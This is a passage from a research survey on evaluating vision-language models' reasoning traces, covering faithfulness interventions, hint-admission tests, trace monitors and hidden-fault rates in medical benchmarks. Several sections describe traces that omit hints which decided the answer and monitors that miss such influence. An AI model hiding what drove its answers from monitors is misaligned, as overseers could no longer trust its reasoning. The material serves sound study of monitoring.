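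Long traces can therefore cause errors even if the model's perception of the image is as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Each new description may introduce an error, and the model tends to rely on the latest one. The two studies used different models and tests, so both this problem and visual forgetting may occur.

### What a box or a text-only grader can miss

Some developers train models to mark the object they are describing, for example with a box. Even a box that matches the reference does not prove that the model used what is inside it. A model could copy the answer to the library question from a caption and then draw a box around April's bar. Chen, Li and Peng tested three models that other researchers had trained to locate things in images or reason about particular regions. These models' AP was only 0.2 points higher than that of the models they were built on, so the training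 had hardly changed where they attended.

Attention has the same limitation. A model may attend to a region without using it, as the VIGOR paper acknowledges. To show that the bar affected the answer, an evaluator would have to change or cover it and ask the question again.

More basically, a grader that cannot see the image cannot tell which statements about it are correct. Ma and colleagues built a detector that reads only the trace, finds contradictory statements, and prompts the model to check them. This raised accuracy by 4.1 points across all their questions. The detector works without the image because it only has to find contradictions, and the model chooses between the statements. To find out which statements were correct, the researchers needed people to compare them with the image. The detector would also flag nothing in response B, which never contradicts itself.

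Reference steps help a text-only grader only with the facts they include. Suppose a trace contains the claim that the chart's vertical axis starts at 20 instead of zero. If the reference omits the axis, the grader cannot tell whether this is an important detail of the chart or a fabrication. A grader that is given the image can check the claim, although it can misread the image too. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, the best grader's counts of misdescriptions per trace correlated at 0.69 with people's counts.

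## Does the reasoning explain the answer and help the reader?

A reasoning trace can describe the image accurately without showing why the model gave its answer. It can also be too long or muddled for anyone to use. Evaluators test for the first problem by interfering with the model's reasoning, and for the second by checking what a reader can learn from the trace.

### What an intervention can show

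A faithfulness test usually changes one thing, such as a step in the trace or part of the image, and checks whether the answer changes too. If an experimenter changes April's value to 75 in response A's trace and the model then answers 45, it took that value from the trace. If it still answers 35, it may have settled on 35 before it wrote anything, in which case the trace played no part, or it may have looked at the chart again and corrected the value.

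The result of deleting a step is ambiguous in the same way. If the experimenter deletes the line about March and the model still answers 35, the line was not necessary, but the model may still have relied on it in the original run and reached the answer in a different way in the new one.

| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a step | The answer depends on what that step states | The model may have ignored the step, corrected it or used another route |
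| Delete a step | The model needed the step, or the gap confused it | The step was not necessary, but the model may have used it originally |
| Cut the trace short | The missing steps affected the answer | The model had probably settled on its answer by then, though later steps may have checked it |
| Remove or alter the image | The model was still using the image | The model may have taken what it needed earlier, or never used the image |
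| Add a misleading hint | The hint influenced the answer, so a faithful trace should mention it | There is no visible influence for the trace to mention |

Answers can also vary between identical runs. Before attributing a changed answer to an intervention, an experimenter needs to know how often the answer changes without one.

### Cutting the trace short

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis stopped open models' reasoning traces after 300 tokens, asked for an answer, and compared the results with those from a 1,024-token limit (*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, June 2026). With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 11.3 points lower under the shorter limit on WeMath, a mathematics test, and 7.4 points lower on LogicVista, a logic test. It scored 0.8 points higher on RealWorldQA, which mainly tests perception.

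The drops in score are good evidence that the later steps contributed to the answers on reasoning problems. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that they did not, because traces that ended before the limit would not have been cut. This may be true of many of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's traces on WeMath and LogicVista, where its scores hardly changed.

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (April 2026) stopped 18 open models after each reasoning step and recorded the probability each gave to every answer option. They conclude that models often choose an answer early and then reinforce it. When the number of steps was not limited, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had typically settled on its correct answers before the first step (a median of step 0). The Thinking version of the same model, which has extra training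 in reasoning, typically settled on its correct answers at step 6 and its wrong ones at step 1.

The study also compares answers before and after reasoning:

Net gain = (wrong answers corrected / answers initially wrong) − (right answers overturned / answers initially right)

On 436 mathematics problems with full text descriptions, reasoning corrected 96 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's 164 wrong answers (0.59) and made 30 of its 272 right answers wrong (0.11). The difference between these two rates is a net gain of 0.48. For the Thinking version, reasoning corrected 185 of 309 wrong answers and made 5 of 127 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.56.

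These counts qualify the conclusion about early commitment. Reasoning changed at least 29% of the Instruct model's answers and 44% of the Thinking model's, so for many questions the trace was more than a justification of the first guess. Early commitment also doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. A person might see at a glance that one bar is about 35 higher than another, then read both values to check. Her notes would accurately record the check, but not how she first arrived at 35.

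### Removing and corrupting pictures

Sammani and colleagues also deleted the image from the model's working memory after 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens of the trace, using 300 questions from each test. Early deletion clearly reduced accuracy, but after about 200 tokens it had almost no effect.

By that point, the models had apparently extracted the necessary information from the image. They may have written it into the trace, where a reader can see it, or kept it only in their internal representations of the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but the trace would be a full account of the visual evidence only in the first case.

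Some systems also create new pictures as they reason, for example by highlighting an object or drawing a line on a diagram. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models use such pictures. It contains 1,200 problems in 12 categories, selected after removing those that a model could usually solve from a caption. The tested model proposes an edit to the image, a separate image editor carries it out, and the model continues reasoning with the edited picture.

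The study compares four settings. In the first, the model reasons in text about the original image. In the second, it proposes edits that nobody carries out. In the third, it receives the edited images, and in the fourth, it receives images that the editor has deliberately made misleading. The first four numeric columns show accuracy, and the last shows how often the model's answer in the fourth setting differed from its answer in the third.

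| Model | Text only | Edits proposed | Edited pictures | Corrupted pictures | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

Edited pictures barely improved o3's accuracy over reasoning in text alone, and they lowered the accuracy of the other three models. Yet corrupting the pictures changed between a third and just over half of the answers, so a model can depend on a picture without benefiting from it. The dependence was clearest in three-dimensional scenes, where corruption lowered accuracy by 5 points (GPT-5.5) to 19.5 points (o3).

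The share of changed answers probably overstates the dependence, because each setting was run only once and some answers might have changed on a rerun anyway. The corruption was also unreliable, since only 68 of the 120 corrupted pictures that people checked met every criterion, such as changing something relevant and looking plausible. On those 68 problems, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%, a loss of six correct answers.

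The ordinary edits were often poor too. GPT-5.4, used as a grader, scored them about 0.6 out of 1 on average for carrying out the model's request. Since the "correct" pictures were sometimes misleading, the difference between the last two settings may understate how much the models rely on the pictures. A model may also have good reason to keep its answer despite a corrupted picture, because it still has the original.

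GPT-5.4 also scored how far the later reasoning in traces from the third setting used the edited picture. Yan and colleagues compared these scores with the effect of corruption. In three-dimensional scenes, the two agreed well. Corruption lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for traces scored as not using the picture, 10.3 for those with some use, and 15.5 for those with clear use. In real-world scenes, accuracy changed by 0.0 points with no use, fell by 5.1 with some use, and rose by 0.7 with clear use. A trace that appears to rely on a picture is therefore only sometimes evidence that the answer depends on it.

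### Does the trace admit what influenced the answer?

The interventions described so far test whether a model uses something visible in its trace or input. A trace may also omit something that influenced the answer. To check for omissions, researchers introduce a known influence and see whether the trace mentions it.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did this with four Qwen models and a set of mathematics problems whose questions and diagrams are both inside the image. They added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint reported the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had bribed a staff member to reveal the solution. They used only problems that the model usually solved without a hint, and sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without:

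Effect of the hint = P(hinted answer with the hint) − P(hinted answer without it)

Most of the hints consistently pushed the models towards the wrong answer. The exception was a cryptic debugging message, which usually had little effect as text but more when it appeared in the image.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then monitored the traces in two tasks. In one, it was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about the hint and judged whether the answer came from the image. Each task's score depends on both catching influenced answers and clearing the rest. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.25.

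The informed monitor did better with the reasoning-trained Qwen3 models, which mentioned the hints more often. The uninformed monitor did better with the older Qwen2.5 models, whose short traces made it easier to notice when the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

Two of the study's examples show why. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not an option, and chose the hinted answer of 90° without mentioning the hint. The trace omits the real influence, but the unexplained jump from 55° to 90° reveals it. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3, then cited the professor's answer of 6 and chose that instead. The uninformed monitor still attributed the answer to the image, apparently because almost all of the long trace was about the diagram.

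In the second example, the trace states what decided the answer, but the monitor fails to detect it. A low monitoring score can therefore come from an unfaithful trace or from the monitor's error in reading it. Changing the monitor did not solve the problem. InternVL3-38B was worse than the original monitor at judging whether answers came from the image, and GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tried on a smaller set, did about as well as the original.

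The result matters to anyone who reads traces to find out what a model relied on, because outside an experiment they don't know which hint to look for.

### The same trace with a different answer

Pan, Xu and Shen, in *The Image Still Has a Say* (October 2026), left the reasoning trace unchanged and altered only how the model used it when producing the final answer.

The model first writes a trace and an answer as usual. The researchers then return to the point just before the answer and shift some of the model's attention from the option it chose and the last reasoning step to the parts of the image most relevant to the question. They move at most 60% of the attention on that text, and never more than a fifth of the total.

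Shifting the model's attention raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six open models and five tests, by an average of 2.6 points. In a separate comparison on multiple-choice questions, it added 3.2 points, while asking the model to answer again from the same trace added 0.4. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, the method corrected 9.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers and made 2.7% of its right answers wrong.

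The same trace can therefore lead to different answers, depending on how much weight the image gets at the end. This is compatible with Sammani and colleagues' finding that models hardly need the image late in a trace, since a model may leave useful information unused. The experiment shows what the image could contribute when its weight is artificially changed, but it is weaker evidence about what determined the original answers. Pan and colleagues also measured how strongly the image supported each option before the change, and they describe those measurements as correlational.

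The method can also make an explanation worse. In one example, the model must say where a plant is from the viewpoint of a person sitting in the picture. The trace repeatedly places the plant to the left, where it appears to someone looking at the picture, so the model chooses a wrong option. After the shift in attention, the model chooses the right option, but the trace still supports the wrong one, so the reasoning no longer explains the answer to a reader.

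### Can a reader answer from the trace alone?

One way to test usefulness is to give a reader the trace and a task. Sammani and colleagues used a sufficiency test, in which a language model acting as judge receives the question and the trace but not the image, and tries to answer:

Sufficiency = questions the judge answers correctly from the trace / all questions

On 250 questions from five tests, the judge was right 76.4% of the time and the models that had seen the images were right 75.9%. The judge gave the same answer as the model on 94.3% of the questions, so it repeated at least three-quarters of the model's mistakes. A trace can reliably convey the model's answer without helping the reader see that the answer is wrong.

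A more basic flaw is that a trace can pass the test by stating the answer. The judge could answer the library question from "The gap is 35 books" alone, although that explains nothing. The judge agreed almost perfectly with the models, but we would expect that whether the traces explained their answers well or simply ended with them. Response B would also pass, although both its readings are wrong.

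An evaluator can make the test stricter by removing the answer, and any sentence that restates it, before the judge sees the trace. For the library chart, "April is at 65 and March is at 30" would still be sufficient, but nothing would remain of a trace that says only "The gap is 35". The evaluator should also measure how often the judge is right from the question alone, since many questions contain clues to their answers. The difference between the two scores would better measure what the explanation adds. But in multiple-choice problems, the last step of the reasoning is often the answer itself, and removing it may damage a good explanation.

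Sammani and colleagues also had the judge assess individual sentences from traces on HallusionBench, a test with yes-or-no questions. In about three-quarters of the traces, support for the correct answer appeared around the middle. This suggests that the traces often contained more than a final statement of the answer, unless some of those middle sentences already gave it.

### What readers do with a trace

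Five people also took the sufficiency test, each answering 50 of the 250 questions. They answered 69.5% correctly and agreed with the model 86.2% of the time. This result is more informative than a rating of how helpful the traces seemed, because it measures what people could do with them. But nobody answered the same questions without the traces, so the result does not show how much the traces helped. The readers also did not have the image, which a real user usually has.

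A test closer to real use would give two groups of readers the image and the model's answer, but give only one group the trace. The evaluator would count how many wrong answers each group rejected and how many right answers it accepted. In response C to the library chart, the trace contains "65 − 30 = 25", so a reader can quickly spot the arithmetic error. A reader who sees only the answer of 25 has to measure the bars. If both groups caught the same number of mistakes, the trace would not have helped with checking, however highly the readers rated it.

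The test should count both the answers readers accept and the ones they reject, because a fluent trace might lead them to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. A similar test could compare the decisions that doctors and other professionals make about real cases.

### Rating clarity and detail

Ratings are cheaper and more common than experiments with readers. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of science and mathematics olympiad problems with several images each. It uses GPT-4o to score each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities and then give an overall score. Three of the qualities bear directly on usefulness.

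| Quality | What a score of 5 requires | What a high score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A concise, well-organised explanation that is easy to follow | False steps that are easy to read |
| Detail | Every key step, without excess length | Steps that had no influence on the answer |
| Use of information | All the relevant facts from the input, and no unsupported ones | Misread images, if the grader relies on the text |

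Some scores can indicate either of two opposite faults. A 2 for detail can mean the explanation is too short or extremely wordy, and a 3 for use of information can mean it omits facts or invents them. A developer would need to read the trace to know which fault it has.

The scale also includes "faithfulness", defined as whether the explanation shows how the answer was, or would be, derived. The grader judges this by reading the explanation. The grader could reasonably give a low score to the trace that jumps from 55° to 90°, but could also give a 5 to a smooth justification written after the fact. The item therefore measures whether the trace supports the answer, and it cannot replace an intervention.

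Experts reviewed reasoning traces from o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro on 100 OMIBench problems and found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Chen and colleagues describe this as a gap between fluent explanations and correct reasoning. This gap is a good reason not to substitute a high clarity score for the other scores.

In the Turkish study from November 2026, *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded two models' explanations of visual puzzles from 0 to 100. Qwen3-VL-Flash scored 54 points lower than the other model on conciseness and clarity, and much lower on two other ratings.

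| Measure | Qwen3-VL-Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 100.0% | 11.0 |
| Conciseness and clarity | 35.75 | 89.90 | 54.15 |
| Logical consistency | 50.05 | 89.91 | 39.86 |
| Agreement with the reference solution | 42.05 | 85.96 | 43.91 |

Qwen may therefore have had problems besides wordiness. Its reasoning may have been less consistent, or the grader may have given it lower logic scores because it was hard to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash might also have favoured explanations from a model in its own family.

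The researchers used the same two models to write example solutions for training, with the correct answer included in the prompt. If the explanations in the table came from that step, their clarity shows how well each model can justify an answer it already has. Such explanations may help a student, but a developer can learn very little from them about how the model would have solved the puzzle.

### When a faithful trace is hard to read

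A faithful trace has to include everything that affected the answer, even confused reasoning. Suppose a model reads April's bar as 70, doubts it, reads it again as 65, considers whether the caption refers to a different year, and then subtracts 30. A full record of this would score poorly for conciseness, while the three steps in response A would score well but hide the model's uncertainty about April's bar.

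The three short steps suit the librarian, who only wants to check the answer. A developer who wants to know why the model often reads bars too high needs to see the false start. A single score for "reasoning quality" would have to favour one reader's needs over the other's.

Rewarding clarity in training could make the problem worse. A model rewarded for tidy traces may learn to leave out doubts and wrong turns that still influence its answers. Graders would then see an improvement even though the traces had become less informative about the model. Longer traces aren't necessarily more faithful, though. A long trace can omit a hint as easily as a short one, and the monitor's failure with Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking shows that a monitor can miss an admission in a long trace even when it is there.

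The two aims conflict mainly when one text has to serve both. A developer can keep the full trace for investigation and give the user a shorter explanation, as several companies already do with summaries. Evaluators would then test the trace with interventions and the explanation with readers, and would also need to check that the explanation includes whatever determined the answer. For the problem with the professor's hint, a summary that gave only the geometry would be clear but badly misleading. The summary "I calculated 2√3 but chose 6 because the professor did" would be just as easy to read and would show the user why the answer shouldn't be trusted.

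## How often does a correct answer come with faulty reasoning?

Estimates range from under 2% to about two-thirds. Much of the spread comes from how researchers counted: what they treated as a fault, who looked for it, and whether they saw the model's full reasoning trace or only an explanation written for a reader. The basic figure is:

Hidden fault rate = correct answers with faulty reasoning / all correct answers

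In the library example, responses A, B and D gave the correct answer and, of these, only B's reasoning was faulty, so the hidden fault rate is 1/3. The share of faulty traces that end in a correct answer is 1/2, because B and C both contain mistakes and only B's answer is correct. Users can use the hidden fault rate to judge how far to trust the reasoning behind a correct answer, while developers can use the second figure to see how many faults they would miss by checking only accuracy.

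### False content in MM-THEBench

The broadest count comes from MM-THEBench, which Huang and colleagues published in early 2026. Its 1,340 questions come from eight older tests and cover material including mathematics, charts, spatial puzzles and screenshots; 119 are about videos. The researchers tested 14 models.

They sort the content of a trace into three categories. Knowledge covers facts the model has to recall, such as what powdery mildew looks like on a leaf. Perception covers information the model takes from the question, image or video. Reasoning covers conclusions the model draws from facts it already has. Each category has subcategories, such as counting under perception and arithmetic under reasoning.

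Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted reference steps for each question, about four on average, and human annotators corrected them. Gemini then turned the steps into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items worth different numbers of points. Scoring has three levels, and a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, acts as grader for all of them:

- At the answer level, it compares the final answer with the key.
- At the step level, it matches the trace to the reference steps, which gives precision and recall.
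- At the rubric level, it decides whether the trace satisfies each item and, if not, whether the model failed because it stated something false.

The rubric level gives a score for each category and an overall score for freedom from false content, the H-score:

H = 100 × (1 − points lost to false content / all points)

The table shows results on image questions for six of the models.

| Model | Text judged | Accuracy | Step precision | Step recall | H-score |
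|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Reasoning trace | 70.6% | 23.4% | 58.3% | 94.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning trace | 61.1% | 25.6% | 53.6% | 93.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Reasoning trace | 54.2% | 17.4% | 46.3% | 91.2 |
| GPT-5 | Written explanation | 67.9% | 39.6% | 59.2% | 94.0 |
| o3 | Written explanation | 65.6% | 37.5% | 59.6% | 95.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written explanation | 67.3% | 39.9% | 70.2% | 95.7 |

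Across all 14 models, step precision ranged from 17% to 40%, while every H-score was at least 90. A model can have a high H-score and low precision because precision also penalises redundant steps. Suppose a model needs three steps to answer the library question but writes nine more that reread the axis, repeat a value or check the subtraction. Its precision is 3/12, or 25%, although nothing in the trace is false.

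The H-score is also lenient. It covers just the items in the rubric, and a single false statement lowers the score only slightly. A perception item is worth an average of 3.7 of a question's roughly 52 points, so a trace that fails only one such item scores 93, even if the misreading determines the answer. An H-score above 90 therefore doesn't mean that more than 90% of the steps are true.

The grader recorded false content in fewer than 15% of traces with correct answers and more than 30% of traces with wrong ones. This result is more useful for estimating the hidden fault rate, but the true rate for correct answers may be higher because the grader isn't given the image and doesn't count a missing step as false content.

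False reasoning led to wrong answers more often than false perception did. For eight models with accessible traces, the researchers compared traces whose false content was only in perception with those where it was only in reasoning. Answers were wrong in 49–65% of the perception cases and 65–85% of the reasoning cases, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the eight models. These figures don't support the paper's claim that false perceptions "rarely lead to wrong answers". Claude Opus 4.1 answered 39% of all image questions wrongly, compared with 59% of those where its only false content was in perception. Still, between a third and a half of the traces with only false perceptions ended in a correct answer, as response B did.

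The two groups in the table are not comparable. The reasoning traces of GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models were hidden, so the researchers prompted these models to write out their reasoning in the reply and judged that text instead. Their precision was 33–40%, compared with 17–26% for the other ten. An explanation written for a reader leaves out false starts and repeated checks, so the difference is weak evidence of how well these models reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an advantage because it had drafted the reference steps.

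### High ratings and low accuracy in MMLU-Reason

A grader can also give high marks to the reasoning of a model that is usually wrong. *MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,083 difficult questions in logic, mathematics, science, code, maps, and space and time. GPT-4o rated each reasoning trace from 0 to 10 on its relevance to the question, its fit with the answer and the consistency of its steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average ratings were between 8.4 and 9.6 on all six subjects, while its accuracy was between 21% and 51%. On code questions, all three average ratings were above 9, but accuracy was 21%, lower than random guessing would give.

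None of the three ratings measures whether the steps are true. Response B to the library chart is relevant, fits its answer and never contradicts itself, so it could score 10 on all three. Tie and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that accurate answers do not guarantee sound reasoning. But they don't report the ratings for correct and wrong answers separately, so the conclusion can't be tested from their averages.

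They also classified the faults in Claude's traces. Inconsistency made up 41.5% of them, overthinking 20.5%, irrelevant content 18.5% and repetition 16.2%. These are shares of the faults, so they do not show how many traces had one. Overthinking and repetition make a trace tedious without making it false, so an evaluator who counts them will report a much higher fault rate than one who counts only false statements.

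### GPT-4V on medical images

The clearest measurement of hidden reasoning faults in medicine comes from a study of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images and is now long out of date. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 207 multiple-choice quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt asked it to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step. Nine physicians, each working in one specialty, compared these sections with the journal's official explanations and rated each section correct, partially correct or incorrect.

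GPT-4V chose the correct answer in 81.6% of cases, while the physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct choices (about 60 of 169) came with a flaw in at least one section of its explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct choices, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. GPT-4V was therefore right with no recorded flaw in only about 53% of all cases.

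The flaws varied in seriousness. In one case GPT-4V described three CT images when there were two. In another it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In a third it chose the right answer without properly ruling out a similar eye condition that has a very different origin. A doctor could easily spot the first mistake, but the third might lead them to accept a diagnosis without the test that distinguishes it from the alternative.

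The 35.5% could be too high or too low. The count appears to include partially correct sections, some of which may lack only a minor detail, and the prompt had asked the model to be concise. But physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties), which suggests that the less successful ones missed some, although the specialties also differed in their cases. When two physicians rated the same 34 cases, they agreed least about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47), where most of the flaws were.

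A model that misreads an image can still choose the correct answer if the text contains enough clues. *OpenMedReason* (2026) tested this by replacing the images in a medical benchmark with blank ones. Five models' accuracy fell by about 25%, while their reasoning scores fell by 30–51%. Scores for perception and for linking evidence to the answer fell most, and scores for medical knowledge fell least. Without the image, a model could still recall facts about a disease and sometimes name it, but could not connect those facts to the patient's case.

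### Newer medical tests

Several later studies score medical explanations, but most report only average scores across correct and wrong answers, so they don't show how often a correct answer came with faulty reasoning.

In the Japanese radiology study from spring 2025, two radiologists rated 368 responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. The responses came from four models answering the same 92 questions. Hirano and colleagues report these median ratings:

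| Model | Radiologist with 2 or 18 years' experience, rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |
| o3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 2 |

Although o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro across the whole study, one radiologist rated Gemini's responses significantly higher, and the other found no significant difference. The radiologists agreed closely overall (weighted kappa 0.855), but each gave a single rating for the whole response, and the answer may have influenced it. In the published example, a brain scan, GPT-4 Turbo put the tumour on the wrong side, while Claude located it correctly but misdescribed how it took up contrast dye. Both models chose the same wrong diagnosis, and both radiologists gave both responses a 1.

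*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores reasoning steps directly. It has one question for each of 1,079 medical images from 24 types of examination. Reference solutions follow up to four stages that clinicians described in interviews: identify the type of image, find the key features, draw a diagnostic conclusion and add further analysis such as treatment. The table shows five of the 18 models tested.

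| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, step by step | Step precision | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B | 63.8% | 57.7% | 62.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 58.3% | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 52.0% | 55.5% | 63.3% | 61.0% |
| Lingshu-32B | 51.8% | 45.0% | 65.7% | 53.8% |

Lingshu-32B, a medical model, had the highest step precision of all 18 models but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5 was much more accurate but had low recall, because it often gave only an answer. Its low recall is therefore partly a failure to follow the instruction to show its steps, and the benchmark cannot be used to judge whether the reasoning it left out was sound.

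Asking for reasoning steps lowered accuracy in 15 of the 18 models. In the errors that Jiang and colleagues examined, a model often misread something early and then built a coherent argument on that mistake. One model treated a narrow angle at the front of the eye, a secondary feature, as primary evidence. It then wrongly diagnosed angle-closure glaucoma and recommended the wrong treatment.

Even when an answer is right, its explanation can contain too little detail to check. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine systems from MediaEval Medico 2025, a competition on images from inside the digestive tract. A text model, Qwen3-30B, scored explanations from 0 to 1 on five qualities. The table shows the scores on four of these qualities for the four top-ranked teams.

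| Team | Correctness | Faithfulness | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Nepal | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| CVG-IBA | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| SSN-InnovateX | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| IReL | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

IReL's explanations were as clear as CVG-IBA's but scored about half as high on faithfulness and completeness. On questions that asked how many instruments were in view, the teams averaged 0.88 for correctness but only 0.45 for completeness, so correct counts often came with incomplete explanations.

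These scores call for caution because the organisers planned expert ratings but did not carry them out at scale. On questions about whether a finding is present, the systems scored 0.93 in the answering task but 0.10 for correctness in the explanation task. A gap that large is hard to believe, and may reflect the grading or the questions more than the explanations. The "faithfulness" scores are also a grader's judgement of the text. Team Nepal's system asked the model extra questions about each image and had a language model summarise the replies, so the explanation did not record how the system reached its answer.

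### How one bad step leads to others

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked at where medical reasoning first goes wrong. This Korean preprint from June 2026 used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and open-ended questions from three medical image tests. GPT-5-mini judged every sentence of each trace. A sentence was valid if it agreed with a reference explanation or contributed directly to the correct answer. For a trace of K sentences whose first invalid one is number k, the researchers calculated:

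First failure point = k / K

Failure accumulation rate = invalid sentences after the first failure / all sentences after it

If the third of ten sentences is the first invalid one, and five of the seven after it are also invalid, the first failure point is 0.3 and the accumulation rate is 5/7, or 71%.

The earlier the first failure, the more likely the final answer was wrong. Traces with wrong answers also had more invalid sentences after the first failure than traces with correct answers. Jung and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which an early mistake causes later ones.

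Part of the pattern follows from the definition of an invalid sentence. A sentence that argues for a wrong diagnosis cannot contribute to the correct answer, so it is invalid unless it matches the reference. Explanations for wrong answers will therefore contain invalid sentences even if the argument is logical. An early failure may also be a sign that the model was going to get the question wrong anyway.

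The training experiment in the same paper partly tests whether early mistakes are the main cause of wrong answers. Before training, 58.6% of first failures came in the first 40% of the trace, in a set of four models that overlaps with the first. The researchers trained the models with larger penalties for early invalid steps in traces that led to wrong answers, and the share fell to 13.4%. Average accuracy on eight tests rose by only 2.3 to 3.9 points, and ordinary reward training achieved most of that gain. If early mistakes were the main cause, removing so many of them should have helped more. The improvement in the traces may be partly superficial, because the grader that measured it had also supplied the rewards.

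### Why the rates differ

Even a low error rate per step can leave many traces with at least one error. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that about 90% of the reasoning steps from leading medical models agree with established knowledge. If errors were independent, about 65% of ten-step traces would contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The survey also cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. At least 66% of the correct diagnoses (63 of every 95) therefore had faulty traces, even if every wrong diagnosis had one too. The survey does not report whether the model used images.

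The lowest figure comes from explanations that models wrote after seeing the correct answer. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) built training data for finding things in medical images by giving models the correct location, asking for an explanation and discarding any that ended with a different location. The paper reports that a medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the explanations and found reasoning errors in 35 (1.75%), although every location was correct.

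| Study | What counted as a fault | Who judged | Text judged | Faults among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Before You Locate* | Reasoning error | One medical expert | Explanation written from the correct answer | 1.75% |
| Huang and colleagues | False content that fails a rubric item | Text-only model | Trace if available, otherwise a written explanation | Under 15% |
| Jin and colleagues | Flaw in any of three sections | One physician per case | Short explanation in the reply | 35.5% |
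| Arthritis study in *Reasoning4Sciences* | Any clinically incorrect step | Experts | Reasoning trace | At least 66% |

The models and questions also differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one choice, and it is not a ranking of models. A physician who flags every incomplete description will find more faults than a text-only grader with a short rubric, even in the same traces. A model that explains a known answer is less likely to show the confusion it might have had in finding one.

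### Wrong answers after mostly sound reasoning

In mathematics, if every step is true and the answer follows from them, the answer must be correct. So a wrong answer after good reasoning must come from an error near the end, as in response C, or a failure to give the answer properly. In medicine, however, the evidence may reasonably support a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

In some tests, models often fail to give their answer in the required form. One part of MM-THEBench asks for the coordinates of a button or other element in a screenshot. GPT-5 got only 1% of these 99 questions right, although it scored 78% in mathematics, and these questions account for about a quarter of its wrong answers on image questions. Huang and colleagues found that some models copied out the placeholder "[y1, x1, y2, x2]" instead of filling in numbers, while others gave a box in the wrong place. The published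 scores don't separate these two errors, although a model that copied the placeholder may have found the element and one that gave the wrong box probably had not.

In MMLU-Reason, 43.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer errors were reasoning errors and 28.2% were misread images. Another 9.4% were violations of the required format, 7.1% were responses with no clear final answer and 4.7% were refusals. These last three categories make up about a fifth of the errors. That is a rough upper limit on the share caused only by failing to give a clear answer in the required format, since a response in the wrong format may also contain bad reasoning.

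The GPT-4V study's error rates for medical knowledge imply that about 24 to 27 of the 207 responses contained flawed knowledge. Of those, 15 had correct answers, which leaves 9 to 12 of the 38 wrong answers. The medical knowledge was therefore correct in roughly 70% of the wrong answers. The study is less informative about the reasoning section because its instructions to physicians described "incorrect" reasoning as leading to an incorrect conclusion. A physician who followed them closely could hardly rate the reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis as sound. The Korean preprint's definition of a valid sentence has a similar effect. Properly measuring how often wrong answers come with sound reasoning requires graders who judge the steps before they learn the correct answer.

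### What this means for current models

Physicians and language-model judges have found correct answers with faulty reasoning in models from GPT-4V to Qwen3-VL. The newest models probably produce some too, but none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the rates found in older models can't be assumed to apply to them.

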